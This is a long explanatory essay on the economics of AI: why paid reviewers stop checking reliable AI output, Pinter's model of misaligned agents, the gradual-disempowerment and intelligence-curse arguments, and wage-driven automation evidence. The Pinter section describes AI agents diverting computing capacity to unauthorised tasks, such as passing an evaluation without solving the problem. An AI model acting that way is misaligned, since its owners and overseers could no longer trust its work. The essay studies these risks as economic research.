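In practice, a reviewer who is paid to check an AI's work can approve an item without reading it, a possibility the models so far have left out. The better the AI, the less likely anyone is to notice. When errors are rare, giving reviewers enough incentive to check carefully becomes very expensive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper of that name.

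A simple case illustrates this. Checking an item costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches any error. The firm cannot see whether the reviewer checked, so it pays an amount W for each item and withholds it only if an error slips through. A reviewer who checks always gets W and is left with W − 1 after the effort. A reviewer who approves everything unread gets W whenever the AI happened to be right, or (1 − p)W on average, where p is the AI's error rate. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

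W − 1 ≥ (1 − p)W, which means W ≥ 1/p

If each error that slips through costs the firm $2,000, its choices are:

| AI's error rate | Pay needed per item | Expected loss without checking | Does the firm pay for checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $200 | Yes |
| 2.2% | about $45 | about $45 | Break-even |
| 1% | $100 | $20 | No |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $2 | No |

The check still takes only $1 of effort, so it would be worth doing at any error rate above 0.05%. Between 0.05% and 2.2%, the firm skips checks that would prevent more harm than they cost.

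A better AI system can even leave this firm worse off. At a 10% error rate, the firm spends $10 per item on review and no errors get through. At a 1% error rate, it gives up on review and loses $20 per item. Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research lists three ways firms may respond: limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept the occasional failure, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Susan Athey and co-authors reached a related conclusion in earlier work on who should have the final decision. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* explains that a firm may do better to leave a decision with a person even when the AI would decide better, because having authority motivates the person to pay attention.

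### Ways around the paradox

At an error rate of 1%, the firm must pay $100 per item, but only $1 of that compensates the reviewer for effort. The other $99 gives the reviewer something to lose. A firm that could fine reviewers $100 for each missed error could provide the same incentive while paying only $1 per item. Few employers can impose such fines, but many reviewers have a salary and a career to lose, so the paradox should be weaker for a well-paid permanent employee than for a contractor paid by the item.

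*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that the problem affects every payment scheme based only on accuracy. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct items and cannot fall below zero, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. More complicated schemes can do better, but their cost still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

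In the example above, the firm could instead pay one bonus for each batch of 500 items, and only if every item is right. At an error rate of 1%, a batch contains five errors on average, so a reviewer who skips the checks will almost certainly lose the bonus. A bonus of about $503, or $1.01 per item, is then enough to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. At an error rate of 0.1%, most batches contain no errors, and the bonus must rise to about $2.54 per item. This is more than the $2 per item the firm expects to lose without checking, so it stops paying for checks. Batching therefore lets the firm keep its reviewers at much lower error rates, but does not remove the paradox.

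Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for reviewers to find. If the firm puts a known error into 5% of items and pays $20 for each one caught, checking earns the reviewer an average of $1 per item. The firm pays this amount whether the AI's error rate is 10% or 0.01%, plus the cost of preparing the errors. Reviewers must not be able to recognise planted errors without doing the check, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real past AI mistakes that people corrected.

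In the paper's tests, this approach cost 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for the same statistical precision. But the tests used existing datasets and assumed that reviewers would respond to incentives as the model predicts, so they do not show how real reviewers would behave. The method also suits image labelling, which involves thousands of similar items with known answers, better than tasks that produce one long result. If an AI agent spends a day reorganising a company's accounts, for example, planting a realistic error in its work could take an expert hours.

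Firms can also reduce the effort each check takes. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier. If a better display cut the cost of that effort from $1 to 10 cents, the pay needed at an error rate of 1% would fall from $100 to $10, and the firm would pay for checks again.

Knowing where the AI is weak also helps. Suppose the 1% of errors all occur in one-tenth of the items, and the firm knows which tenth. The error rate there is 10%, so the firm can pay $10 to have each of those items checked and leave the rest unchecked. An AI system with predictable weaknesses can therefore be better for oversight than one that makes the same number of mistakes at random.

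### Reviewers who misjudge the AI

Spending less time on each item can be a sensible response to better AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to give each project. When the AI improves, a worker who judges the AI accurately spends less time per project, finishes more projects, and succeeds at more in total.

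Qi and Wang find that when workers overrate an AI, making it more capable can, within some range, reduce total output. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker handles 10 projects with the old system and 90% succeed, which makes 9 successes. With a better system, the right choice might be 14 projects at the same success rate, or about 12.6 successes. A worker who trusts the system too much might instead take on 20 and succeed at 40% of them, which makes 8. Workers who underrate the AI still benefit from improvements, but more slowly.

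The two models imply different remedies. Qi and Wang's worker has made a mistake, so accurate information about the AI helps. Bastani and Cachon's reviewer doesn't check because they know exactly how rarely the AI fails, so telling them that it is right 99% of the time would only confirm their decision.

### Whether markets restrain AI agents

Commercial pressure may also encourage oversight, because a firm loses money when its AI does something other than its job. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies how far this incentive protects firms and everyone else. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, defines misalignment narrowly, as an AI agent diverting computing capacity from the work its owner intended to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem.

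Each firm in the model has a fixed amount of AI capacity, A, of which the agent diverts an amount b. The agent chooses b to maximise

m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work, and f(b) is the score the agent gets from the unauthorised task. The factor m is the share of profit the owner can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that would hit all firms at once. If the disaster has probability q and would leave a fraction ρ of output intact, then m = 1 − q + ρq. The disaster becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity.

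Falling wages can discourage diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms have less use for the people who work alongside them, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that cares about profit has more to lose by diverting further. The size of this effect depends on the technology. For example, if a 1% increase in labour raises output by 0.5% and a 1% increase in useful AI work raises it by 0.4%, then output and wages would fall by 24% when agents everywhere halved their useful work. The profit from one more unit of useful AI work would rise by 52%, compared with 15% if wages had stayed the same.

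The shared disaster counteracts this because it would reduce profits without affecting the agent's score from the unauthorised task. If the extra diversion raised the probability of disaster from zero to 20%, and a disaster would destroy 80% of output, the reward for useful work would rise by 27% instead of 52%. If the probability rose to 50%, the reward would fall by 9%, and agents would have a reason to divert even more. The same economy can therefore settle into either little diversion and high profits or much diversion and low profits.

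In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification that reduces their agents' incentive to divert. If the harm from diversion stays inside the firm, and leaving aside effects on wages, an owner has good reason to buy enough of it. When the risk of disaster is shared, owners buy too little, because each treats the probability of disaster as something the firm cannot influence. For example, suppose each of 1,000 firms could spend $10,000 on an audit that recovers $6,000 worth of diverted capacity and lowers every firm's expected disaster losses by $20. The audit would be worth $26,000 to all the firms together but only $6,020 to the firm paying for it, so no owner would buy it. If it recovered $12,000 worth of capacity, each owner would buy it for that benefit alone.

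More verification does not always help. Pinter finds that if all firms verify more and keep the same AI capacity, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' reason to divert. A small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off. In the one-sector version, firms can also buy too much AI capacity because they ignore their effect on wages and on the shared risk. In a two-sector example, however, more AI in one sector improves the behaviour of agents in the other, and firms buy too little.

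Prices restrain diversion only because Pinter assumes that agents care about their owners' profits. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. To gauge the size of the problem, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion and only one possible outcome. This is weak evidence, since the values are informed guesses, and Pinter describes the exercise as exploratory.

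### Gradual disempowerment

Firms that stop checking their AI systems give up control of particular tasks. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of whole institutions in a similar way, through many small decisions that each make commercial or political sense. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or deceiving anyone.

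Laws and elections are part of the reason institutions serve people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions also do so because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. A ruler who ignores the population risks strikes, unpaid taxes and an army that will not fire on protesters.

The next premise is that AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly all of these roles. This is a much stronger claim than saying AI will displace many workers, because it covers management, administration, policing and cultural work, and leaves people few new kinds of work to move into. Albrecht's argument about what people buy with their savings suggests that customers might continue to prefer human teachers, carers or performers. If they did, institutions would still need people for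 that work.

Competition then makes the substitution hard to avoid. A firm that keeps people in charge for their own sake has higher costs than its rivals, and a government that does so may fall behind other countries. As in the Layoff Trap, seeing the danger does not give any single firm or government a reason to stop. Human oversight can disappear in the same way, because a manager who must approve every decision slows down a system that could act immediately.

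Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have less influence over institutions that no longer need their labour. For example, a government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies would have less to fear from a taxpayers' revolt, and a firm that sells mainly to other automated firms would have less reason to care what households prefer.

When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in another. Companies that grow rich from automation can pay for lobbying and shape public opinion, which makes laws against further automation less likely. By the time most people want to reverse the process, they might lack the money, skills or political power to do it.

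### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They start from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest. A government that lives on oil revenue does not need a productive population to tax, so it has less reason to provide good schools or listen to complaints. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on any government or company that can earn its income without people.

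A government that cared only about revenue would fund schooling only if it added more to later tax receipts than it cost. If schooling a child costs $150,000 and adds $300,000 to the taxes that person later pays, the government gains $150,000. If AI reduces the extra tax to $50,000, the government loses $100,000. A government that needs parents' votes may keep the school open anyway, so the argument depends on how much governments care about revenue and how much they care about voters.

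The two arguments differ in who ends up with power. Kulveit and colleagues worry that nobody may be in control, because institutions run largely by AI could drift away from what any person wants. Drago and Laine worry more about a small group of people who own AI systems that obey them perfectly. Research that made AI more obedient could therefore reduce the first danger but not the second.

Norway is the standard counterexample to the resource curse. It already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. Institutions that exist before the money arrives seem to matter a great deal. The comparison with AI is imperfect. Norwegians still had to work in other industries, whereas Drago and Laine imagine AI that does nearly all work. On the other hand, an oilfield belongs to whoever controls the land, while several companies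 and countries can build AI, which should make it harder for one group to keep the income to itself.

### Ownership, votes and regulation

In both arguments, ordinary people's power comes mainly from their labour. If citizens owned the AI companies, through pension funds or a public fund like Norway's, they would have an income without working and would remain customers whom firms had to please. This would address much of the economic worry but less of the worry about control, because a pension fund that seeks the highest return will usually favour replacing people when that is profitable. Share ownership is also very unequal in most countries, and owners who cannot defend their property themselves depend on the government to keep respecting it.

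Voting gives people power that does not depend on their work. Pensioners are the clearest example. Most have left the workforce, but democratic governments spend heavily on them and avoid offending them. This counts against the simple claim that governments neglect unproductive people. A defender of the disempowerment argument can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that they vote in a system still run by people. An election matters only if officials and soldiers accept the result. If AI systems replaced them, whether the result took effect would depend on whom the systems obeyed.

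Lawmakers could interrupt this process by making firms liable for harm, requiring human approval for certain decisions, or taxing AI profits and distributing the money. Required human approval can still suffer from the contracting paradox, because a reviewer who has to sign off on thousands of correct decisions has little reason to read them. Rules may also drive business to countries without them. These problems with particular policies do not show that governments will be unable to act. The disempowerment argument also depends on firms and governments replacing people faster than voters can respond, and neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor *The Intelligence Curse* establishes how fast that replacement would be.

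### A smaller share of a larger economy

David Autor and B. N. Kausik argue in *Resolving the Automation Paradox* (2026) that wages can rise while the *labour share*, the fraction of national income paid to workers, falls, although people often take a falling share as a sign that workers are getting poorer. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it rises if automation raises output per worker by a larger proportion than it lowers the share.

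A standard formula for output shows how this can happen. If k is the amount of capital per worker and s the labour share, and everything else about technology stays the same, then

output per worker = k^(1 − s), and the wage = s × k^(1 − s)

With k set at 10 for illustration, the results are:

| Labour share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.51 | 1.51 |
| 50% | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 43% | 3.72 | 1.60 |
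| 30% | 5.01 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 7.94 | 0.79 |

Wages rise as the labour share falls from 60% to about 43%, and decline as it falls further. Autor and Kausik prove a more general version, in which the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrial countries, so some further automation should raise wages there.

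This is a good answer to anyone who infers poverty from a falling labour share. It is a weaker answer to the disempowerment argument, which is about how much institutions need people. In the formula above, output is zero without workers even when their share is only 10%, so a general strike would still stop the economy. Kulveit and colleagues, and Drago and Laine, worry about an economy that could keep running through a general strike.

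In a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo, which Catalini and colleagues describe, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on. Labour's share of income approaches zero, but total wages are at least as high as before. People could therefore earn more than they do today and still have almost no power to disrupt the economy by refusing to work, because the remaining human work is not essential.

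## Evidence that wages and labour shortages steer automation

In nearly all of these models, firms automate more when people become more expensive to employ. This is hard to test because automation also changes wages. Firms also deploy AI where they expect the highest returns and face the fewest obstacles, as Lee notes, so simply comparing adopters with other firms reveals little about causes. The more convincing studies use changes in wages or labour supply that the firms did not cause.

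### Wages and automation patents

Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, tested whether higher wages lead machinery makers to invent more automation. They first had to identify automation patents, but no technology code used by patent offices identifies inventions that replace workers. Searching individual patents for keywords is unreliable because inventors describe similar machines in different words, and a term like "automatic" also appears in "automatic transmission".

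They therefore classified categories of patents instead of individual patents. Using about 268,000 machinery applications to the European Patent Office, they calculated the share of patents in each narrow category that used terms such as "robot", "numerical control" or "labor". They then counted every patent worldwide in the top 5% of categories, where that share was above 48%, as an automation patent. This misclassifies some individual patents, but as one would expect of a measure of automation, US industries that used more automation-intensive machinery saw larger falls in routine work and in the labour share between 1980 and 1998.

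A company such as Siemens sells machines in many countries, so the wages that matter most to it are those its customers pay. Hémous and colleagues had no customer records, so they estimated each firm's markets from the countries where it had patented machinery between 1971 and 1994, since firms rarely pay for a patent where they do not expect to sell. They gave larger economies more weight, then used these weights to average manufacturing labour costs across 41 countries. The 3,236 firms in the sample accounted for more than half of the world's automation patents in machinery from 1997 to 2011, counting only inventions for which firms sought patents in at least two countries.

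The main result is that a 1% rise in low-skill wages leads to 2% to 5% more automation patents two years later, an elasticity of 2 to 5. For example, if a group of firms has 60% of its market in Germany and 40% in the United States, and wages start out equal, a 5% rise in German low-skill wages alone raises the average wage their customers pay by 3%. Firms that would otherwise have filed 100 automation patents between them would then file between 106 and 116. The effect is visible only across many firms, because the median firm in the sample filed two automation patents in fifteen years.

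Some estimates compare firms based in the same country in the same year, which helps separate the effect of wages abroad from that of changes at home. For example, a tax reform in Germany affects all German machinery makers, but a pay rise in Italy matters more to those that sell there. The table gives the range of estimates for a 1% rise in wages.

| Wages that rise by 1% | Automation patents | Other machinery patents |
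|---|---|---|
| Low-skill, all countries | +2.2% to +3.6% | +0.3% to +1.7% |
| Low-skill, foreign countries only | +4.2% to +5.3% | +1.1% to +1.7% |
| High-skill, all countries | −1.6% to −2.8% | −0.7% to +0.3% |
| High-skill, foreign countries only | −2.9% to −4.5% | −0.6% to −1.5% |

The right-hand column is a check on whether booming foreign demand explains the result. If it did, the same firms should also have filed more patents for other machinery. Almost none of the estimates there differ statistically from zero, but they are imprecise, and those based on foreign wages do not rule out an effect of 4%.

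High-skill wages have the opposite effect, probably because factories need skilled people to program and maintain the machines. Automation therefore depends on how expensive the replaceable workers are relative to the people who run the machines, and a general pay rise would do little. With one pair of the estimates, +2.72 and −2.64, a 10% rise for everyone changes the number of automation patents by less than 1%.

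Inventions also build on one another, whereas adoption stops rising once every firm has the machine. Hémous and colleagues simulated a permanent 10% fall in graduates' pay relative to that of other workers. Automation's share of machinery patents rose by 4.3 percentage points, and more than half of the rise came from firms learning from one another's inventions. The simulation left out the effect of the new machines on wages, so it is not a forecast.

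### Minimum wages and the Hartz reforms

Wages can change for many reasons, so Hémous and colleagues also studied changes that governments made. In data on 22 countries, a 1% rise in the minimum wage led to about 2% more automation patents. Estimates using only foreign minimum wages were less consistent, and one of the three was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Hémous and colleagues then looked at a policy that made labour cheaper. Between 2003 and 2005, Germany's Hartz reforms loosened the rules on temporary work, cut long-term unemployment benefits and lowered social contributions on low-paid jobs. Low-skill labour costs stopped growing while high-skill costs kept rising. The researchers left out German firms, which the reforms could have affected in other ways, and compared foreign firms that sold more or less to Germany. Before 2005, automation patenting had been rising slightly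 at firms that sold more to Germany, relative to the others. After 2005 this trend reversed, as did the trend in automation patents relative to other machinery patents.

The German reforms support the direction of this effect much better than its size. Between 2005 and 2010, automation patents grew about 27% less at a firm with a tenth of its market in Germany than at a firm with none. The June 2024 manuscript presents this as consistent with its main results, because low-skill pay in Germany fell by 12.3% relative to high-skill pay, compared with the rest of the world, and an elasticity of 2.5 would then imply a 31% fall in patents. But that calculation applies to a firm that sells only in Germany. A firm with a tenth of its market there should be exposed to roughly a tenth of the wage change, which implies a fall of about 3%. The gap also narrowed after 2010, perhaps because the effect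 was temporary or because the financial crisis had disrupted the comparison.

### When farms lost their seasonal workers

The end of the US bracero programme was a far more abrupt change. From 1942, agreements with Mexico let American farms hire Mexican workers for a season, almost half a million a year at the peak. The government ended the programme in December 1964 to improve pay and employment for American farm workers.

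*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) used archival records to compare states that had relied on braceros with states that had not. Braceros had made up about a third of seasonal farm workers in the six most exposed states, which included California and Texas. In the paper's model, losing that many workers would have raised farm wages by about 13% if farms had changed nothing else, and by about 3% if they had only added more of the equipment they already used. The data were inconsistent with both predictions. Wages did not rise faster in exposed states than elsewhere, and farms there did not hire noticeably more Americans. Farms also do not seem to have hired the same people illegally, since border apprehensions barely rose for several years.

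What farms did instead depended on whether a suitable machine existed. Clemens and colleagues found these changes in the exposed states, compared with the others:

| Crop | Machines in 1964 | After the programme ended |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Harvesters on sale, but few in use | Rapid switch to harvesters in California, small and brief fall in output |
| Cotton | Machines already harvested 78% of the crop | Further mechanisation, small and brief fall in output |
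| Sugar beets | About 40% of farms thinned and weeded by machine | Faster mechanisation, larger and longer fall in output |
| Lettuce, celery, asparagus, strawberries, pickling cucumbers | None comparable | Large and lasting fall in output |

Tomatoes are the clearest case. Harvesters that roughly doubled output per worker had been available since the late 1950s, but most growers bought them only when the braceros left. Ohio, which had employed few braceros, saw no similar jump in adoption. But the tomato comparison covers only two states, and the sugar beet records include only one year after the programme ended.

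Lettuce growers could not buy a machine to replace their workers, but inventors began to work on the problem. San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, searched the text of 2,563 US harvesting patents from 1948 to 1985 for crop names and matched them to 16 crops. Foreign workers' share of seasonal labour in 1964 ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce. For each additional percentage point of foreign labour in a crop, inventors filed 3.3% more patents after the Bracero guest-worker programme ended. A crop with a foreign share one standard deviation (16 points) higher gained nearly three more patents a year, compared with an average of about four per crop before the programme ended.

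San found that patents rose almost immediately and stayed higher for at least 15 years. The quick rise suggests that some inventions were nearly ready. The effect was stronger for the tasks that needed the most labour. The sample of 16 crops is small, although the result held when San added other crops and when San predicted each crop's reliance on foreign workers from its distance to the Mexican border. The new inventions did not fully make up for the lost workers. In the states that had taken part in the programme, farm values fell more in the counties that had depended on it most.

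### Ageing populations and Japanese care homes

Ageing reduces the supply of workers more gradually. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared countries and found that ageing led them to adopt and invent more robots. Hémous and colleagues combined these results with the effect of ageing on US factory pay, and roughly estimated that a 1% rise in factory workers' relative pay goes with 3.9% more robot adoption and 1.5% more robot patents. Comparisons between countries are less reliable than the bracero studies, because countries that age quickly differ in many other ways. Japan and Germany, for example, also have unusually large machinery industries.

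Studies of Japanese nursing homes examine what happens to staff once a home has robots. A home that struggles to find carers may buy robots for that reason, so comparing homes with and without robots could make it look as if robots cause shortages. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, addressed this problem by using differences in local subsidies. According to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021), 36 of Japan's 47 prefectures offered subsidies in the 2018 financial year, and prefectures typically paid half the cost of a robot, up to about $1,000. Some homes therefore had robots because they were cheaper there, regardless of how hard it was to find staff.

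Eggleston and colleagues found that robots made it easier for nursing homes to keep staff and increased the number of carers and nurses on flexible contracts. This conclusion holds only if the subsidies affected staffing solely through robots, and a prefecture that subsidised robots might also have helped homes to recruit. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's later *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* followed homes over time and found a similar pattern, but it shows only an association, which was strongest for robots that monitor residents. In homes with robots, carers spent more of their time on tasks that need a human touch, staff used physical restraints less, and fewer residents had pressure ulcers.

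These robots helped carers rather than replacing them. A shortage of workers can therefore also lead employers to adopt technology that complements their workers, at least where a machine cannot do the whole job and the employer still wants to hire.

### Labour problems in the press and AI investment

These studies all cover machines that do or assist physical work. Hémous and colleagues leave AI to future research. Li, Huang and Shi write in *Forced to Change?* (2025) that the labour-related reasons for investing in AI are still poorly understood. They studied one such reason, bad publicity about how a firm treats its workers.

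Li and colleagues followed US public companies from 2010 to 2018, using records of reported labour incidents from the data company RepRisk. They measured AI investment by counting each firm's advertisements for AI-related jobs. They found no change in AI investment in the year of an incident, but it was 15% higher a year later and nearly 18% higher after two years. Firms did not increase their spending on other information technology in the same way.

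The firms seemed to want AI mainly to automate high-skilled work, whereas investment in traditional automation targeted other workers. After they invested in AI, they used less labour and the press reported fewer labour problems at them. In the University of Miami's *Labor feeling the squeeze from AI's advance*, Wei Shi, one of the researchers, suggests that firms look for ways to need fewer workers in the long run because resolving workers' complaints can be expensive.

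The size of the effect is uncertain because firms with reported incidents differed from the others. They were about twenty times as large and three times as likely to have collective bargaining, and large firms attract more press coverage and have more money for AI. When Li and colleagues weighted the other firms to resemble those with incidents, the estimate fell to about 13% and was only weakly significant. But the two groups' AI investment had not been diverging in the three years before an incident, which suggests that the effect was not simply the continuation of an earlier trend.

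Bad publicity also differs from a labour shortage or a pay rise, because a firm may want to avoid disputes with its staff even when it can easily hire more. Job advertisements mostly show which firms are building their own AI systems, and would miss a firm that only subscribes to one. The data also end years before generative AI came into common use. Neither of the University of Miami's two examples of the effect fits the study well. IBM launched its watsonx platform in 2023, after the data end, and Uber's self-driving cars would replace drivers rather than highly skilled staff.

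### When AI specialists are scarce

A shortage of workers can also slow AI adoption if the missing workers are the ones who would install and run it. *Pay and Beyond* (2025), a study of the rewards for AI skills, cites OECD findings that people with specialised AI skills make up only about 1% of the workforce and that a lack of relevant skills remains an important constraint on adoption. Many firms hire these specialists as needed and do little to train their existing staff, which leaves skill gaps when the labour market tightens. Adoption has still risen, from about 7% of firms in OECD countries in 2021 to 20% in 2025.

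The two kinds of shortage can cancel each other out. For example, an AI system might save a firm $300,000 a year in clerical wages but need $250,000 of specialists' time and $20,000 of computing.

| Change in pay | Clerical wages saved | Cost of specialists and computing | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $270,000 | $30,000 |
| Clerks' pay rises 10% | $330,000 | $270,000 | $60,000 |
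| Clerks' pay rises 10%, specialists' pay rises 20% | $330,000 | $320,000 | $10,000 |

A tight labour market that would double the saving from automation if it affected only clerks can nearly eliminate that saving if it also affects specialists. Hémous and colleagues found the same pattern in machinery, where higher pay for skilled workers discouraged automation.

A firm that buys a finished AI product needs fewer specialists to get started, but it may have nobody who can tell whether the product is working properly. A shortage of AI skills could therefore slow careful adoption more than careless adoption.

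### From machines to office work

The tomato growers' behaviour is probably the finding that carries over best to AI. They already had access to a working machine, and a sudden shortage of workers made them use it. Many offices likewise have access to AI systems that they have not yet adopted or use only lightly. Where AI cannot yet do the work, the lettuce growers' experience suggests that a shortage will reduce output first and encourage invention later.

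The elasticity of 2 to 5 describes firms that make specialised equipment for factories in particular countries, so it should not be applied to AI. A general-purpose AI model can serve many occupations and countries at once, so a pay rise for one group of workers in one country adds little to the incentive to develop one. Wages are more likely to influence the products that firms build on top of such models, such as an agent that handles insurance claims.

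Even the direction of the effect is less certain for professional work. In factories, the workers who are replaced by machines and the workers who run the machines are mostly different groups with different pay. In an office, the same accountants may both do the work that AI could take over and check the AI's output. As in the GDPval calculation, a rise in their pay would increase both the saving from using AI and the cost of checking it. Li and colleagues' results suggest that firms use AI to automate skilled work, but not that they automate more of it when skilled pay rises.

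San points out that the effect could also limit itself. If AI displaces many workers, labour becomes cheaper and easier to find, which weakens the incentive to develop more labour-saving AI. The incentive would weaken only if displaced workers could compete for the jobs developers want to automate next. A surplus of former call centre staff, for example, would do little to lower radiologists' pay.

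Employers can see some automation mistakes more easily than others, and this difference is important for AI risk. A grower can tell within hours whether a harvester is crushing the tomatoes. But a firm that gives work to an AI system because it cannot find enough accountants may not discover the system's errors until an audit, and the shortage also leaves it with fewer people to look for them.

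## What AI developers choose to build

Makers of factory machinery seem to respond to what their customers pay workers. It is harder to tell whether AI developers do the same, because most sell general-purpose models that can replace one worker and help another. Some evidence comes from what developers say they are building, how they test it, and what their customers use it for.

### Stated aims

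OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system could do most people's present jobs better than they do. But the definition does not include cost, so a firm would still have to compare the system's price with a worker's wage. The news site The Information reported in 2024 that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had used a financial test instead, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could earn about $100 billion in profit.

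A few start-ups say openly that they want to automate jobs. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize in 2025 to automate all work. In their launch announcement, they measured the possible market by workers' total pay, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and over $60 trillion worldwide. Developers could not earn nearly that much. If AI did a $100 task for $10, the seller would receive only $10, and competition between sellers could push the price even lower.

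Mechanize sells AI developers simulated workplaces for training their models. A model receives a task and a computer to do it on, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the approaches that succeed. This works best for tasks whose results software can check, and Mechanize began with programming. That choice fits the theory of induced innovation, because programmers are expensive, but the ease of checking code would explain it equally well.

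Slogans are weaker evidence of developers' aims. Artisan, which sells an AI sales agent, put up billboards telling firms to stop hiring humans, but billboards are meant to attract attention. Investment totals also reveal little about aims. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but much of it went to a few companies and deals, and a company that trains a general-purpose model is paying both for uses that automate work and for uses that complement workers.

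### Tests built from paid work

The tests developers use to measure progress also reveal something about their aims. To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a hospital supplier's client.

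OpenAI tests its models on some of the work that costs US employers most. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presents the test as a way to communicate how AI can help people. But graders compare a model's finished work with a professional's. This comparison is better evidence of whether AI could replace the professional on that task than of how well the two would work together.

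The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built a harder test of the same kind, the Remote Labor Index. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past projects from freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork, and kept 240. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average was 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

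| Test | Best result at launch (2025) | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins or ties against a professional | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index, automation rate | 2.5% (Manus) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026), 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5, latest) |

The April figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and the latest automation rate comes from the leaderboard of Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. GPT-6 Astra is close behind at 20.83%, a difference of one project out of 240. OpenAI seems to have stopped using GDPval, since its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists several other tests of professional work but no GDPval score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis still runs a version of GDPval, which Claude Opus 5.5 leads, but it ranks models against one another and so doesn't show how they compare with people.

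### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects. Most GDPval tasks require research and writing, and usually produce a document or spreadsheet. The freelance projects skew towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. A low automation rate on these projects therefore does not measure how well AI does remote programming or bookkeeping.

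Both tests also leave out much of what a job involves. GDPval gives the model all the context it needs and excludes tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, teamwork and anything else that requires dealing with the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even near-perfect scores would not mean AI could take over whole occupations. Brand and Burnham expect people in these jobs to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

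Part of the rise in the automation rate comes from giving the agents more resources. At launch, each agent had $30 to spend per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and Brand and Burnham report a time limit of one hour. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the limits were up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, and agents had more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it. A real client could buy the same extras, so the higher rate is more realistic, but it does not measure improvement in the models alone.

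At these success rates, a client might not save money by using AI. If Claude Fable 5 succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, trying it on every project would save about $100 per project in freelancers' fees (15.8% of $633). But running it could cost up to $150, and somebody would have to check the result. The first successes were also on cheaper work, as Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their total value. A sensible client would use AI only for the kinds of project it usually gets right. These are not necessarily the short ones, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer.

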